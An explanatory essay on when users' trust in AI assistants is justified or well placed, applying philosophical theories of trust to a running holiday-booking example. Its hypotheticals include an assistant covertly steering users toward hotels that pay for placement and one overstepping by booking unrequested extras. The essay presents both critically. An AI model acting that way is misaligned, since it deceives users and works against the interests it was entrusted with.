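# When Users' Trust in AI Assistants Is Justified and When It Is Misplaced

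## What it means to trust an AI assistant

An AI assistant is an AI system that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user through ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

Early chatbots produced text for the user to act on, while current assistants can also act themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that run all the time and start work without a prompt. Mediasat reports that a dot can watch a user's email and calendar, browse websites on its own remote computer and, with the user's permission, sign in to accounts. For some subscribers in the United States, it can also make payments if the user confirms each one. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*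 describes a dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Anyone who hands a task to an AI assistant expects it to be able to do the task (competence) and to act in the user's interest (alignment). Users can rarely check either in full, so they have to trust the assistant to some degree, and it matters whether that trust is justified. Philosophers have studied this question for trust between people, and Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) applied that work to assistants in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*. The team worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so they were writing about a kind of product their employer makes. They called their approach speculative because capable assistants that act for users across many domains did not yet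 exist, though they do now.

In one of their examples, a user thinks of the assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes. In fact, the developer (the organisation that builds the assistant or offers it) has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to choose and book a week by the sea in May for two adults and a child, for under $3,000 and with no flight before dawn. The assistant searches, chooses a flight and a hotel, shows them to the user, and pays once the user agrees. Assistants can already do this kind of task. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes an AI agent that searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight on a major airline after the customer had approved the fare. Planning travel with AI is already common. ATC News' *IATA's 2026 Global Passenger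 Survey* (2026) reports that 49% of travellers surveyed by the airlines' trade association had done it, and 19% had used AI to look for the cheapest flights.

### Trusting someone to do something

Trust usually has a three-place form, "A trusts B to do X", even when people say only that they trust a friend. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants while you are away but not to look after your daughter. Some philosophers think that trust in a person as such is more basic, since an infant trusts its mother with no particular task in mind. Most take the three-place form as basic, and it is plainly the more useful one for assistants. A user might trust an assistant to find a cheap flight but not to judge whether a beach is safe for a small child.

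People's answers to "Do you trust AI?" change when the question names a specific task. Skift Research and McKinsey asked travellers about separate steps of a trip. The Tribune's *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning* reports that 71% were comfortable letting AI suggest initial ideas and 67% letting it narrow and compare the options, but only about half would let it make the booking. Just 16% had completed a booking with an AI tool, but that figure is a poor measure of trust because it also depends on what sellers allow. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports, for example, that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers.

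Trust also makes the person who trusts vulnerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* says in its opening lines that we would not need to trust others if we had a guarantee that they would come through. The holidaymaker could lose money, a week's leave, and perhaps control over card and passport details. Watching closely can reduce the risk, but past some point it replaces trust. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, and then secretly follows the friend's car the whole way, has stopped trusting. Other precautions are compatible with trust. In another case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance, but still trusts the teenager. A holidaymaker who pays a little more for a refundable fare is like that parent. One who repeats the whole search by hand is more like the person following the friend, and also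 loses most of the benefit of having an assistant.

Confirming each payment removes only some of the user's vulnerability. The user can refuse a charge that is too high or a flight on the wrong day. But the user approves the hotel on the screen without seeing the forty others that the assistant passed over, and choosing among the hotels was most of what the user delegated.

The remaining parts of trust are the expectations that the other party is competent at the task and willing to do it. Booking the holiday takes more competence than it seems to, because the assistant has to turn a vague request into a booking with exact dates and conditions. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, quotes the chief technology officer of the travel-technology company Travelport on a trip to New York: "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close." Mills also reports that the executive regards unexpected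 disruptions, such as delayed and rerouted flights, as the hardest part of servicing trips with AI, so an assistant that books well may still cope badly when a flight is delayed.

Willingness is harder to define for a computer program, and Manzini and colleagues instead use alignment between the assistant and the user's values and interests. An assistant that steers its user towards hotels that pay it may be excellent at searching, but it fails because it doesn't use that skill for the user. Misalignment and lack of skill can look identical to the user. For example, a needlessly high fare could come from a clumsy search or from a bias towards an airline that paid.

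### Reliance, betrayal and trustworthiness

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something further. In Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, to rely on something happening is to plan around the supposition that it will, even with some doubt. A holidaymaker can rely on the weather in May, or on an alarm clock to get everyone up for the airport, without trusting either in any interesting sense.

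The usual test for telling trust from mere reliance comes from Annette Baier and is based on what reaction would be fitting when things go wrong. If the alarm clock fails, the family may be disappointed, even furious, but the clock has not betrayed them. If a human travel agent promised to find them the best hotel for the money, then took a commission to send them to a worse one, that would be a betrayal. By this test, the family trusted the travel agent but merely relied on the clock.

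The test concerns which reaction would be appropriate, not which one people have. People shout at printers, and they can feel betrayed by a friend who failed them by accident, though Karen Jones has argued that the feeling is out of place there. So a user's feeling of betrayal does not show that the user trusted the assistant. The holiday example falls between the clock and the travel agent. An assistant that books the hotel that paid has done what the corrupt travel agent did, but it is unclear whether a program can betray anyone, or whether the complaint should go to the developer. The answer depends on what trust requires beyond reliance (goodwill, say, or a commitment), and philosophers disagree about that.

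Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Trust is the user's attitude, while an assistant is trustworthy for a task if it deserves to be trusted with it. An assistant may be able to book holidays well even if nobody lets it, and a bad assistant would not become trustworthy by gaining a billion users. Adoption figures are therefore at best evidence of trust, and they can overstate it, since some people use a tool they distrust because it is free or their employer insists on it.

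### Justified trust and well-placed trust

Because a user's trust may not match an assistant's trustworthiness, trust can be good in two ways. It is justified when it is reasonable on the evidence the user has, and well placed when the assistant deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction, using the terms "justified" and "well-grounded", and loosely calls trust "warranted" if it is good in either way. For AI assistants, it is more convenient to call trust warranted only when it is both justified and well placed.

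The holiday shows how the two combine. Hold the request fixed and vary only what the user knows and what the assistant is like.

A careful user, for example, has booked four trips through an AI assistant and compared the fares each time with those on the airlines' own sites. A consumer group has tested the assistant's hotel rankings and found no sign that anyone pays for placement. If the assistant is as good as this evidence suggests, her trust is both justified and well placed, and therefore warranted.

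Now suppose that last month the developer secretly began selling places in the hotel rankings. The careful user has the same evidence as before, and it still supports trusting the assistant. She books the hotel it recommends for her family, which paid for its place and costs $400 more than a better one nearby. Her trust was justified but misplaced. The developer is at fault, since she made no mistake in reasoning and nothing she had looked at would have revealed the paid rankings.

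A different user installed the assistant this morning and trusts it because it has a warm voice and remembered his daughter's name. The assistant happens to search well and takes no payment for placement, so he gets a good holiday at a fair price. His trust is well placed but unjustified, because an assistant that sold its rankings would have sounded just as warm. He is lucky, which is easy to miss because nothing goes wrong. Manzini and colleagues warn that human-like features encourage users to see an assistant as being on their side, and that developers may add these features to make the product appealing.

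If the same trusting newcomer uses the assistant with the paid rankings, his trust is neither justified nor well placed. He ends up in the same overpriced hotel as the careful user, but he had no evidence for his trust, and in his case having some might have helped.

None of the users can tell from their own position whether their trust is well placed. The careful user's position feels the same to her before and after the developer sells the rankings. She can control only how good her evidence is, which matters only because good evidence makes misplaced trust less likely, though it can't rule it out.

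How one holiday turns out is weak evidence of whether the assistant that booked it is trustworthy. A trustworthy assistant may book a hotel whose boiler breaks the night before, and one that sells its rankings may pick the best hotel in town because that hotel happened to pay. On the performance-theoretic account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Carter, trust succeeds on a given occasion if and only if the other party takes care of the task as entrusted, much as an archer's shot succeeds if it hits the target. That is a sensible way to judge one booking, but someone deciding whether to hand over the next ten needs to know whether the assistant is consistently competent and aligned.

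Manzini and colleagues separate the two senses in a footnote. They write that it ultimately matters whether the trusted party is trustworthy, but users have to act on the evidence they have, so the paper uses "justified" in the evidential sense. In their undemanding version of that sense, a user with good reason to trust is justified in trusting but not necessarily wrong to hold back. The careful user could therefore book by hand without making a mistake. Later in the paper, however, they call trust "justified" when the assistant is actually trustworthy. The slip matters because the two senses call for different remedies. Better evidence can make users' trust more justified without improving the assistant. Ending the paid rankings makes everyone's trust better placed, including that of the man who liked the voice.

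### Distrust

Distrust is more than the absence of trust. Someone who distrusts an AI assistant with a holiday booking thinks that it would botch the booking or skew it to profit someone else. They avoid the assistant for that reason, or double-check everything if an employer makes them use it. Someone who has never thought about letting an assistant book a holiday neither trusts nor distrusts it, and a user who makes her own booking because she enjoys comparing hotels isn't showing distrust. Distrust also doesn't require a belief in ill will, since, as Katherine Hawley points out in the discussion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, one can distrust a person simply for being careless.

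Distrust, like trust, can be unjustified or misplaced. Imagine a user who reads one story about another company's chatbot inventing a hotel, and so refuses to let a trustworthy assistant handle a booking. This distrust is unjustified because one failure of a different product is thin evidence about this one, and it is misplaced because the assistant is in fact trustworthy. The user spends an evening searching and may get a worse fare. Refusing help with more important tasks means losing more. Manzini and colleagues mention personalised education and productivity at work, and they expect that assistants may come to control access to healthcare or government benefits, which could then be hard to get without one.

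Philosophers have written much less about misplaced distrust than about misplaced trust, presumably because they think misplaced trust does more harm. With AI assistants, which does more harm depends on the task. If the task is to suggest ten beaches, wrongly trusting the assistant wastes a few minutes, and wrongly distrusting it may well be the worse mistake. Wrongly trusting it is worse when the task involves a credit card and three passports.

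Manzini and colleagues also expect more distrust among older people and among communities that earlier technologies have harmed, so refusing to use assistants could widen existing inequalities. But some of this distrust may be justified even where it is misplaced. A person whose community was harmed by earlier systems has evidence for caution, and may be reasoning as well as the careful holidaymaker did when she booked the hotel that had paid. Urging such a person to be more trusting would be asking them to disregard that evidence. If the new assistant deserves their trust, somebody has to give them evidence of it.

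## The view that an assistant can only be relied on

Some philosophers think that only people, and perhaps organisations made up of people, can deserve trust, so no evidence could show that an AI assistant does. On this view, a family can rely on an assistant to book a holiday, much as it relies on an alarm clock to wake everyone up, but trusting the assistant would be a mistake about what kind of thing it is. These philosophers take their idea of trust from Annette Baier, Richard Holton and Karen Jones, who were writing mainly about trust between people.

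### What trust adds to reliance

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop, though they no longer trust it. They may count on security guards to frighten poisoners off, or on the shopkeeper's wish for profit, but neither requires anyone to care about the customers. For Baier, trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards you. This explains her test of betrayal, since an alarm clock can't betray anyone if it has no goodwill to withhold.

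Baier also compares trusting to entrusting, in which you hand over something you value and give the other person some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted, even if she meant it kindly. This part of the theory fits AI assistants well. Unlike an alarm clock, a holiday assistant has discretion, in its case over hotels and flights, and it would overstep as the babysitter did if it booked an unrequested helicopter tour. The theory is harder to apply when it comes to goodwill, which the babysitter has and the assistant apparently lacks.

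According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holton's theory (1994) holds that trusting people involves treating them as responsible for their actions (taking the "participant stance" towards them) and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail.

Jones (1996) describes trust as a feeling of optimism about someone's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that your counting on them will move them to act. The optimism also affects how you interpret what they do. If you trust a friend who is late, you don't conclude that she has no regard for your feelings. An assistant may well tell a family that it understands how much their holiday means to them, but it meets Jones's condition only if their dependence on it actually moves it to act.

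### The argument and its defenders

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument in order to resist it. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person trusting it, or adheres to moral obligations towards that person.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
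3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this argument, an AI system cannot be untrustworthy in the way a swindler is, because it is not the kind of thing that can be either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Oddly, this means that a user who suspects an assistant of favouring hotels that pay cannot, strictly speaking, distrust it. She can only doubt that it is reliable, or distrust the company behind it.

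*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the fullest defence of this view. It responds to an expert group set up by the European Commission, which had proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations that make it. Ryan divides trust into five parts and finds that three apply to AI: people can be confident in it, it can be competent, and people can be vulnerable to what it does. The other two do not apply, because AI cannot betray anyone and has no suitable motive. He argues that it cannot have goodwill, because it feels nothing and so nothing matters to it. It also cannot have a moral commitment to the user, because it cannot properly be blamed. If an assistant books the wrong week, it can apologise, but someone else has to take responsibility for the mistake.

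Ryan considers an easier standard, on which trusting someone means predicting that they will do what you need. He rejects it with an example from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but Ryan thinks it would be wrong to say they trust him.

Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* (2024), apply the argument to assistants. They begin with an American couple who sued Google after its navigation app led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them. They argue that trust requires the trusted party to accept an obligation to the other, and that a program that carries out instructions cannot be under one. They add that it seems absurd for a person to be vulnerable to betrayal by an AI system. This second point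 adds little, since whether a machine can betray anyone is part of the dispute.

Their explanation of why people talk about trusting assistants at all is more useful. One simple voice interface covers so many functions that users can't easily say what they are relying on it for. Developers also design assistants to be sociable, and assistants usually state things without expressing doubt. If this explanation is right, the popularity of trust talk reflects how developers build assistants and is weak evidence of whether assistants deserve trust.

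### Who answers when an assistant fails

Defenders of the view also worry about how talk of trusting AI affects responsibility. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, criticized the group's guidelines in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and says the phrase is about developing future markets. He points out that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company more effective at behaving unethically.

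Ryan fears that if people call AI trustworthy, companies can pass the blame to it. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies answer for other products that harm people, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* goes further and treats trust in an AI tool as a metaphor for trust in the people who design or use it.

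The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't support the argument's premises, because a word can apply even if using it has bad effects. The word also may not have the effect Ryan fears. He reports that manufacturers of self-driving cars, his own example, were accepting responsibility, and the couple with the navigation app sued Google. People ordinarily can trust an agent and still hold its principal responsible. For example, a customer can trust a clerk at a travel agency and still expect the agency to pay when the clerk loses the booking.

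### Does trust require goodwill?

The first premise is weak if it rests on goodwill alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Onora O'Neill object that we can trust people, such as strangers, without assuming they have any goodwill towards us. Baier could reply that the goodwill may be minimal, like that of a stranger who gives you directions and doesn't want you to get lost. But Jones gave up her goodwill theory because she came to think that this kind of reply makes the idea of goodwill empty. If goodwill means friendly feeling, it leaves out too many people we trust, and if it covers conscientiousness and every other decent motive, it just means having some positive motive.

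Critics also say that goodwill isn't sufficient for trust. Holton gives the example of a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. This objection doesn't weaken the case against trusting AI, though it is sometimes listed alongside the first as if both did. If trust requires goodwill and something more, an assistant without goodwill is even further from qualifying.

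Dropping goodwill therefore removes only half of the first premise, and a defender can still appeal to responsibility. Margaret Urban Walker, whose theory builds on Holton's, argues that we trust people when we hold them responsible for acting as they should, whatever their motives, even fear of penalties. Potter's employer might then count as trustworthy, which casts doubt on Ryan's use of him as an example. An assistant still would not count as trustworthy if nobody can sensibly hold it responsible.

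Ryan holds that only full moral agents can betray us. That seems too strict a standard for trust, since Baier discusses a parent who trusts a child to post an important letter, and a child is not a full moral agent. Still, a child can care about letting a parent down and can learn to take responsibility, so the example supports a lower standard than Ryan's, but not clearly one that an assistant could meet.

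*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* raises a more basic objection to the first premise, which is that Ryan applies expectations from human relationships to AI without showing that they belong there. Ryan's defenders can reply that most philosophers think other kinds of trust make sense only if they share important features with trust between people. But that leaves open which features are important. *Beyond the algorithm*, for example, favours a theory by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp in which goodwill strengthens trustworthiness but isn't required for it, and an AI system's obligations come from its function. If an account of that kind is right, the premise is false.

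### Do assistants lack motives and responsibility?

The second premise looks obvious for an alarm clock but less so for an assistant that acts by itself. Jones wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By "artificial" she may have meant organisations, since the sentence before it counts firms and government bodies among things with wills, though the phrase alone seems to include AI agents. In the same passage, which *Trust in Technological Systems* (Nickel 2011) quotes at more length, she says that we can't trust machinery, and gives her computer and her old car as examples. She doesn't say whether we can trust a machine that is also an agent.

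Firms raise a different problem for the argument, because they have no feelings of their own, yet Jones thinks we can trust them, and Ryan also leaves room for trust in organisations. If feeling were necessary, neither of them could say this without further explanation. The obvious explanation is that a firm consists of people who have feelings and can answer for what it does. Ryan mentions the view that trust in an organisation is really trust in its members, though he doesn't commit himself to it. An assistant has no members, so a defender who gives this explanation can accept trust in firms and still exclude assistants. But "having a will" then means having people inside, which is narrower than Jones's generous wording suggests.

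Ryan also limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, because he considered anything more general speculative. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis likewise describe AI systems as performing predetermined tasks. Neither description fits OpenAI's dots well. The agent that proposed a refund on the television did something that its user never requested and probably no engineer specified. In a minimal sense, it has a goal and acts on it.

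A goal in this sense falls short of the kind of motive Baier or Jones had in mind, because the assistant might pursue the refund in the same way whether or not anything about the user mattered to it. Acting without a prompt does not make it answerable either, since it has no money to repay and may lose nothing by being blamed. Greater autonomy therefore weakens the comparison with clocks more than it weakens the second premise.

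"Category mistake" seems to be the wrong name for the error of trusting an assistant. Attributing a colour to a number is a category mistake because no invention could give numbers colours. Zanotti and colleagues assume that current AI systems lack motives and moral responsibility, but they point out that someone could see no reason in principle why future systems should not have them, and they leave that question open. If such systems are possible, the second premise is a claim about what today's assistants happen to lack, and it could become false. Defenders can still say that trusting today's assistants is a mistake, but they would have to call it a mistake of fact rather than a category mistake.

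### Feeling betrayed by a machine

People do sometimes say that machines betray them. In *betrayed by technology*, an undated Machine Design column, an engineer writes that "we feel betrayed" when devices crash or lose our data. This is thin evidence because it is a remark about computers in general, not a study of people who use assistants. It is also easy to answer. The columnist reminds readers a few lines later that a computer is not a person, so the feeling may be real but misplaced.

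Herman Tavani, a philosopher of technology, accepts this reply in an example that Ryan retells. Tavani imagines that his wife needs to get to hospital, and the robot chauffeur of a self-driving car won't drive through a red light. He says he would feel let down by the robot, but that it would be unfair to accuse it of betrayal, because its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

The reply shows that feeling betrayed doesn't make an assistant trustworthy, but not that users merely rely on assistants. On Holton's theory, trust depends on the stance of the person who trusts, and Stamatiou and Karakonstantis concede that users often take the participant stance towards voice assistants, applying the same rules to them as to people. Such users may really trust the assistant, even if they shouldn't. The claim that an assistant can only be relied on is therefore better as advice than as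 a description of what people do.

Nickel questions whether betrayal and disappointment are the only possible reactions to a failure. If you bet on heads and the coin lands tails, you have no reason to be angry with the coin. But if a vending machine fails to register a good coin, some annoyance seems reasonable, because the machine was supposed to take it. Nickel thinks the annoyed person feels entitled to have the machine work, beyond merely predicting that it will, but doesn't accuse it of betrayal. He calls the attitude behind this reaction trust, and Ryan would presumably call it reliance, so they could agree about everything the user feels and disagree only about what to call it. Nickel claims only that the attitude exists and makes sense, not that it is ultimately legitimate.

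### What users would still need to know

If the view is right, the careful user whose assistant booked the overpriced hotel can be disappointed with the assistant, but her complaint is against the developer that secretly sold places in the rankings. Her evidence supported relying on the assistant just as much as it supported trusting it.

If assistants are only tools, the man who liked the assistant's warm voice has no excuse for skipping the consumer group's report. O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, expects competent people with the same evidence to agree about how reliable something is, but not about whom to trust. Someone who trusts a friend beyond the evidence may have loyalty or a shared history to appeal to, but someone who merely relies on a tool has no such defense.

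Calling an assistant "reliable" instead of "trustworthy", as Ryan recommends, still leaves open what it is reliable at. An assistant that always picks the hotel paying the highest commission is very reliable from its developer's point of view. It may never miss a date or lose a booking, and it would get full marks on a test that counted completed bookings. The family still needs to know whether the assistant can do the job and whose interests its choices serve, even if it has no motives of its own. Because the assistant can't be held responsible for a bad booking, they also need to know which company will be before they pay.

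## The view that an assistant can itself be trusted

An assistant doesn't obviously need feelings to book a good hotel. Several philosophers and computer scientists therefore define trust, or trustworthiness, without requiring a human-like motive, so that an AI assistant can qualify. They disagree about what to require instead, and so about when trust in an assistant is warranted, meaning that the trust is reasonable given the user's evidence and the assistant deserves it.

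### Commitments

Katherine Hawley (2014) explained trust in terms of commitments instead of motives. In her example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because she is bad at judging quantities. If you come to count on the leftovers, you rely on her but don't trust her, because she never committed to feeding you. If she had promised you lunch, you could trust her to bring it, and her reasons for keeping the promise wouldn't matter.

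Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, discuss a later version of Hawley's theory, on which being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A trustworthy person therefore tries to keep her commitments and is careful not to promise more than she can do. This would be a useful standard for assistants. An assistant would fail it as soon as it told a family it would watch for fare drops all month, if it had no means of doing so.

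But it is unclear whether an assistant can commit to anything. Saying "I'll watch the fares" isn't enough, since a recorded message could do that. Simion and Kelp consider the idea that design creates something like a commitment, so that a system built to diagnose cancer is "committed" to finding tumours. They reject it because a design can be bad. Suppose the designers didn't design their system to recognise the most common tumours. It would still do everything it was designed to do, so it would count as just as trustworthy as a system that finds them. By the same reasoning, an assistant that a developer designed to favour paying hotels would keep all its commitments by booking the overpriced one.

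Simion and Kelp object that someone can meet Hawley's standard, which is to break no commitments, by never making any. A self-driving car that never commits to taking you anywhere breaks no commitments, but it is surely less trustworthy than one that usually gets you there. Hawley's reply is that people take on further commitments when they enter a role such as doctor or parent. Simion and Kelp doubt that this reply works for machines. A particular product has a design plan, but nobody drew up a plan for cancer-diagnosing systems in general, so the further commitments would have no source.

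The simpler answer is that the developer makes the commitment. A company that advertises its assistant as finding the best hotel for the money has made a commitment customers can hold it to. Trust would then be warranted if the company keeps this commitment and the user has good reason to expect that it will. But this is trust in the company, and Hawley might not have accepted even that. Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups* that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance didn't apply to them.

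### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that one form of trust doesn't require the trusted thing to be an agent. Trusting something in this sense means not questioning that it will do its task. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that it will with a disposition to deflect questions about whether to accept this. A novice climber hanging from a rope relies on it while worrying that it will break, whereas an experienced climber trusts the rope and thinks about the route. Nguyen lost this kind of trust in other drivers after a head-on collision, though he relied on them as much as before and thought no worse of their intentions.

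Nguyen also responds to Baier's test of betrayal. People feel betrayed by a failing memory, although nobody thinks that memory has goodwill. He argues that this happens because we build some things so closely into how we think and act that their failure feels like part of ourselves failing. An assistant that runs someone's calendar and email could easily become one of those things.

The attitude concerns particular tasks, not general opinions. A scientist who studies the failings of human memory still trusts her own memory if she acts without hesitation on what she remembers about breakfast. Likewise, a user who agrees that AI makes mistakes, and even approves each payment, still trusts an assistant if they book every hotel it suggests. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues have a similar view of medical AI. As Zanotti and colleagues describe it, a physician begins to trust a system when they rely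 on it without gathering more information about how well it works.

Nguyen's definition of trust doesn't cover when a thing deserves trust. He allows people to investigate first, as a climber might trust a rope because it has held many times, and he calls people gullible if they let new technology into their lives too readily. So this kind of trust would be warranted if the user had good grounds to stop asking questions and the assistant continued to deserve it. But the assistant may stop deserving it after the user has stopped asking questions. Nguyen points out that a service like Google Search can change how it works without its users knowing.

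*Caveat Usor*, a short paper that applies Nguyen's idea to AI, recommends pairing the attitude with vigilance, a readiness to suspend trust when signs of malfunction appear. The user doesn't look for such signs, since that would end the trust. Vigilance seems sensible for mistakes users can see, such as a booking for the wrong month. It would do little about secretly paid rankings, because users would see no sign that a hotel was slightly worse than the best one.

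### Functions and values

Simion and Kelp hold that to be trustworthy is to have a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. A system can get a function from what its designers intend it to do, or from the history of its kind, if such things have benefited people by doing something and this helps explain why they still exist. Knives have the function of cutting for both reasons. When the two conflict, the function that comes from history takes priority. This deals with the badly designed cancer system, whose function is to find tumours because people keep making such systems for that purpose, whatever this one's designers intended.

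On this theory, trustworthiness comes in degrees, and the context determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition has to be. The obligations also differ between kinds of system. Simion and Kelp think that a system for scoring creditworthiness should be explainable, since rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. They don't require a diagnostic system's workings to be explainable, because patients would understand little of the explanation.

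Trust in a holiday assistant would then be warranted if the assistant is strongly disposed to do what holiday assistants are for, and the user has good evidence of this. Knives have a long history that shows what they are for, but holiday assistants have no such history. They might survive because travellers get good holidays, or because hotels pay commission. If commission is the better explanation, an assistant that steers users towards those hotels may be functioning properly. Simion and Kelp could reply that travellers would abandon assistants that served them badly. They probably would abandon terrible ones, but an assistant that costs each family an extra $50 without their noticing could last for years. The theory needs a further claim about whose benefit counts.

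*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a response to Simion and Kelp, requires that the technology be reliable and that the other agents involved be trustworthy. A developer that secretly sold places in its rankings would fail the second requirement, even if the software worked well.

Zanotti and colleagues bring in values more directly. They accept that trusting an AI system differs from trusting a person, but argue that in both cases someone is vulnerable and faces a risk, and trust requires something beyond reliability. With people, this is something like goodwill or a moral obligation, while with AI systems it consists of ethically important features of their design and use, such as fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy. Zanotti and colleagues draw on guidelines from the European Commission's expert group, which list technical robustness and safety as only one of seven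 requirements for trustworthy AI.

On their view, a family's trust would be warranted only if the assistant found good hotels and was open about how it ranked them, and the family had good reason to think so. Secret payments from a hotel would count against the assistant even in a week when that hotel happened to be the best.

This defence probably wouldn't persuade Ryan. He could agree that AI systems should be fair and transparent and still keep the word "trust" for people. Zanotti and colleagues' main example, that some algorithms for detecting skin cancer perform significantly worse on dark skin, also supports his view a little. This is unfair, but it also makes the algorithms less reliable for patients with dark skin, and a test that included enough of these patients would have revealed the problem. Paid rankings are a better example for their purpose, because an assistant could favour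 hotels that pay for placement and still book good ones.

### Would the trust change if the assistant did?

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) give the most precise account in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They borrow from Hawley and Jonathan Tallant the idea that trust is directed at a "contract", meaning any specific behaviour the user counts on, written down or not. An AI model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model with respect to that contract if she perceives the model as trustworthy and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.

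The family's holiday involves several contracts. The assistant should keep the cost under $3,000, avoid flights before dawn, rank hotels without regard to payment, and protect the card details. It might deserve trust on the budget but not on the rankings, so asking whether it is trustworthy overall isn't very helpful. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state which contracts their models keep, so that users don't assume one that the developer never meant to uphold.

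They also hold that trust requires risk. In a collection of seven datasets that researchers use to study explanations of language models' outputs, they judged that only two or three involved enough effort and possible harm for it to be meaningful to ask about trust. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

Jacovi and colleagues define a user's trust as warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which means that changing the model's ability to keep the contract could change the trust. Their example is a system whose large budget paid for both accurate predictions and an attractive interface. A user who trusts the system because of its interface is right that it predicts well, but her trust would stay the same if the predictions got worse and the interface didn't change. Her trust is therefore unwarranted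 by their definition, even though the system works as she expects. They also mention a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

They turn the definition into a three-step procedure: measure the user's trust in the model, change how trustworthy the model actually is, and measure the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

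A researcher could test the man who trusted his assistant because it had a warm voice and remembered his daughter's name. She asks how willing he is to accept its choice of hotel without checking, and he answers nine out of ten. She then replaces the ranking system with one that sells places in the ranking, keeps the voice and the memory for names, and lets him book a few more trips. If he still answers nine, he was not responding to the quality of the rankings. She could also restore the original ranking system and make the voice flat. If his answer then drops to four, most of his trust came from the voice. Jacovi and colleagues don't include this reverse step, but it would help to identify the cause of his trust.

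A friendly tone might still be some evidence of quality, if developers who can afford to perfect the voice can also afford to perfect the search. But the causal test shows that depending on this connection is a mistake, because it fails when a developer spends money only on the voice, and the man would be slow to notice.

The careful user, who compared fares and read the consumer group's report on hotel rankings, meets the causal test more reliably on some contracts than on others. If her assistant began to miss cheap fares, she would notice when she compared fares and would trust it less. If the developer began to sell places in the hotel rankings, her trust would fall only if the consumer group repeated its test. Her trust in the rankings therefore passes the causal test only while somebody keeps checking them.

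Taken literally, the definition is too generous, because nearly everyone's trust would count as warranted. It requires only that some change in the model could change the trust, and even the man who liked the voice would presumably stop trusting the assistant if his family landed in the wrong country. The three-step procedure is better because it measures how much the trust changes, but the result depends on how large a change the researcher makes and how long she waits. A useful version would test failures that are likely and that matter to the user. For a holiday assistant, those are more likely to be hidden fees and mediocre hotels than flights to the wrong country.

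Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a model's trustworthiness can lead users to trust it. Users may understand how the model actually reasons and find that this matches their idea of good reasoning, as when an assistant rejects a hotel because of building work next door. Or they may rely on evidence of its behaviour from expert opinion, records of real use, or tests. In that case they are trusting the evaluation method, so the tests have to resemble the tasks users will give the model.

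### Reliable processes that nobody can inspect

Reliabilists in the theory of knowledge hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. Most people can't explain how eyesight works, but they are justified in believing there is a chair in front of them when they see one. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) applied this idea to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step, and called the result computational reliabilism. They argued that scientists can judge a simulation's reliability from checks of the program, whether its results hold up when the assumptions vary, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

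This view is attractive for AI assistants because nobody can follow every calculation a large model makes when picking a flight. If the assistant reliably finds the cheapest fare, a user can be justified in believing that this fare is the cheapest without knowing how the assistant found it.

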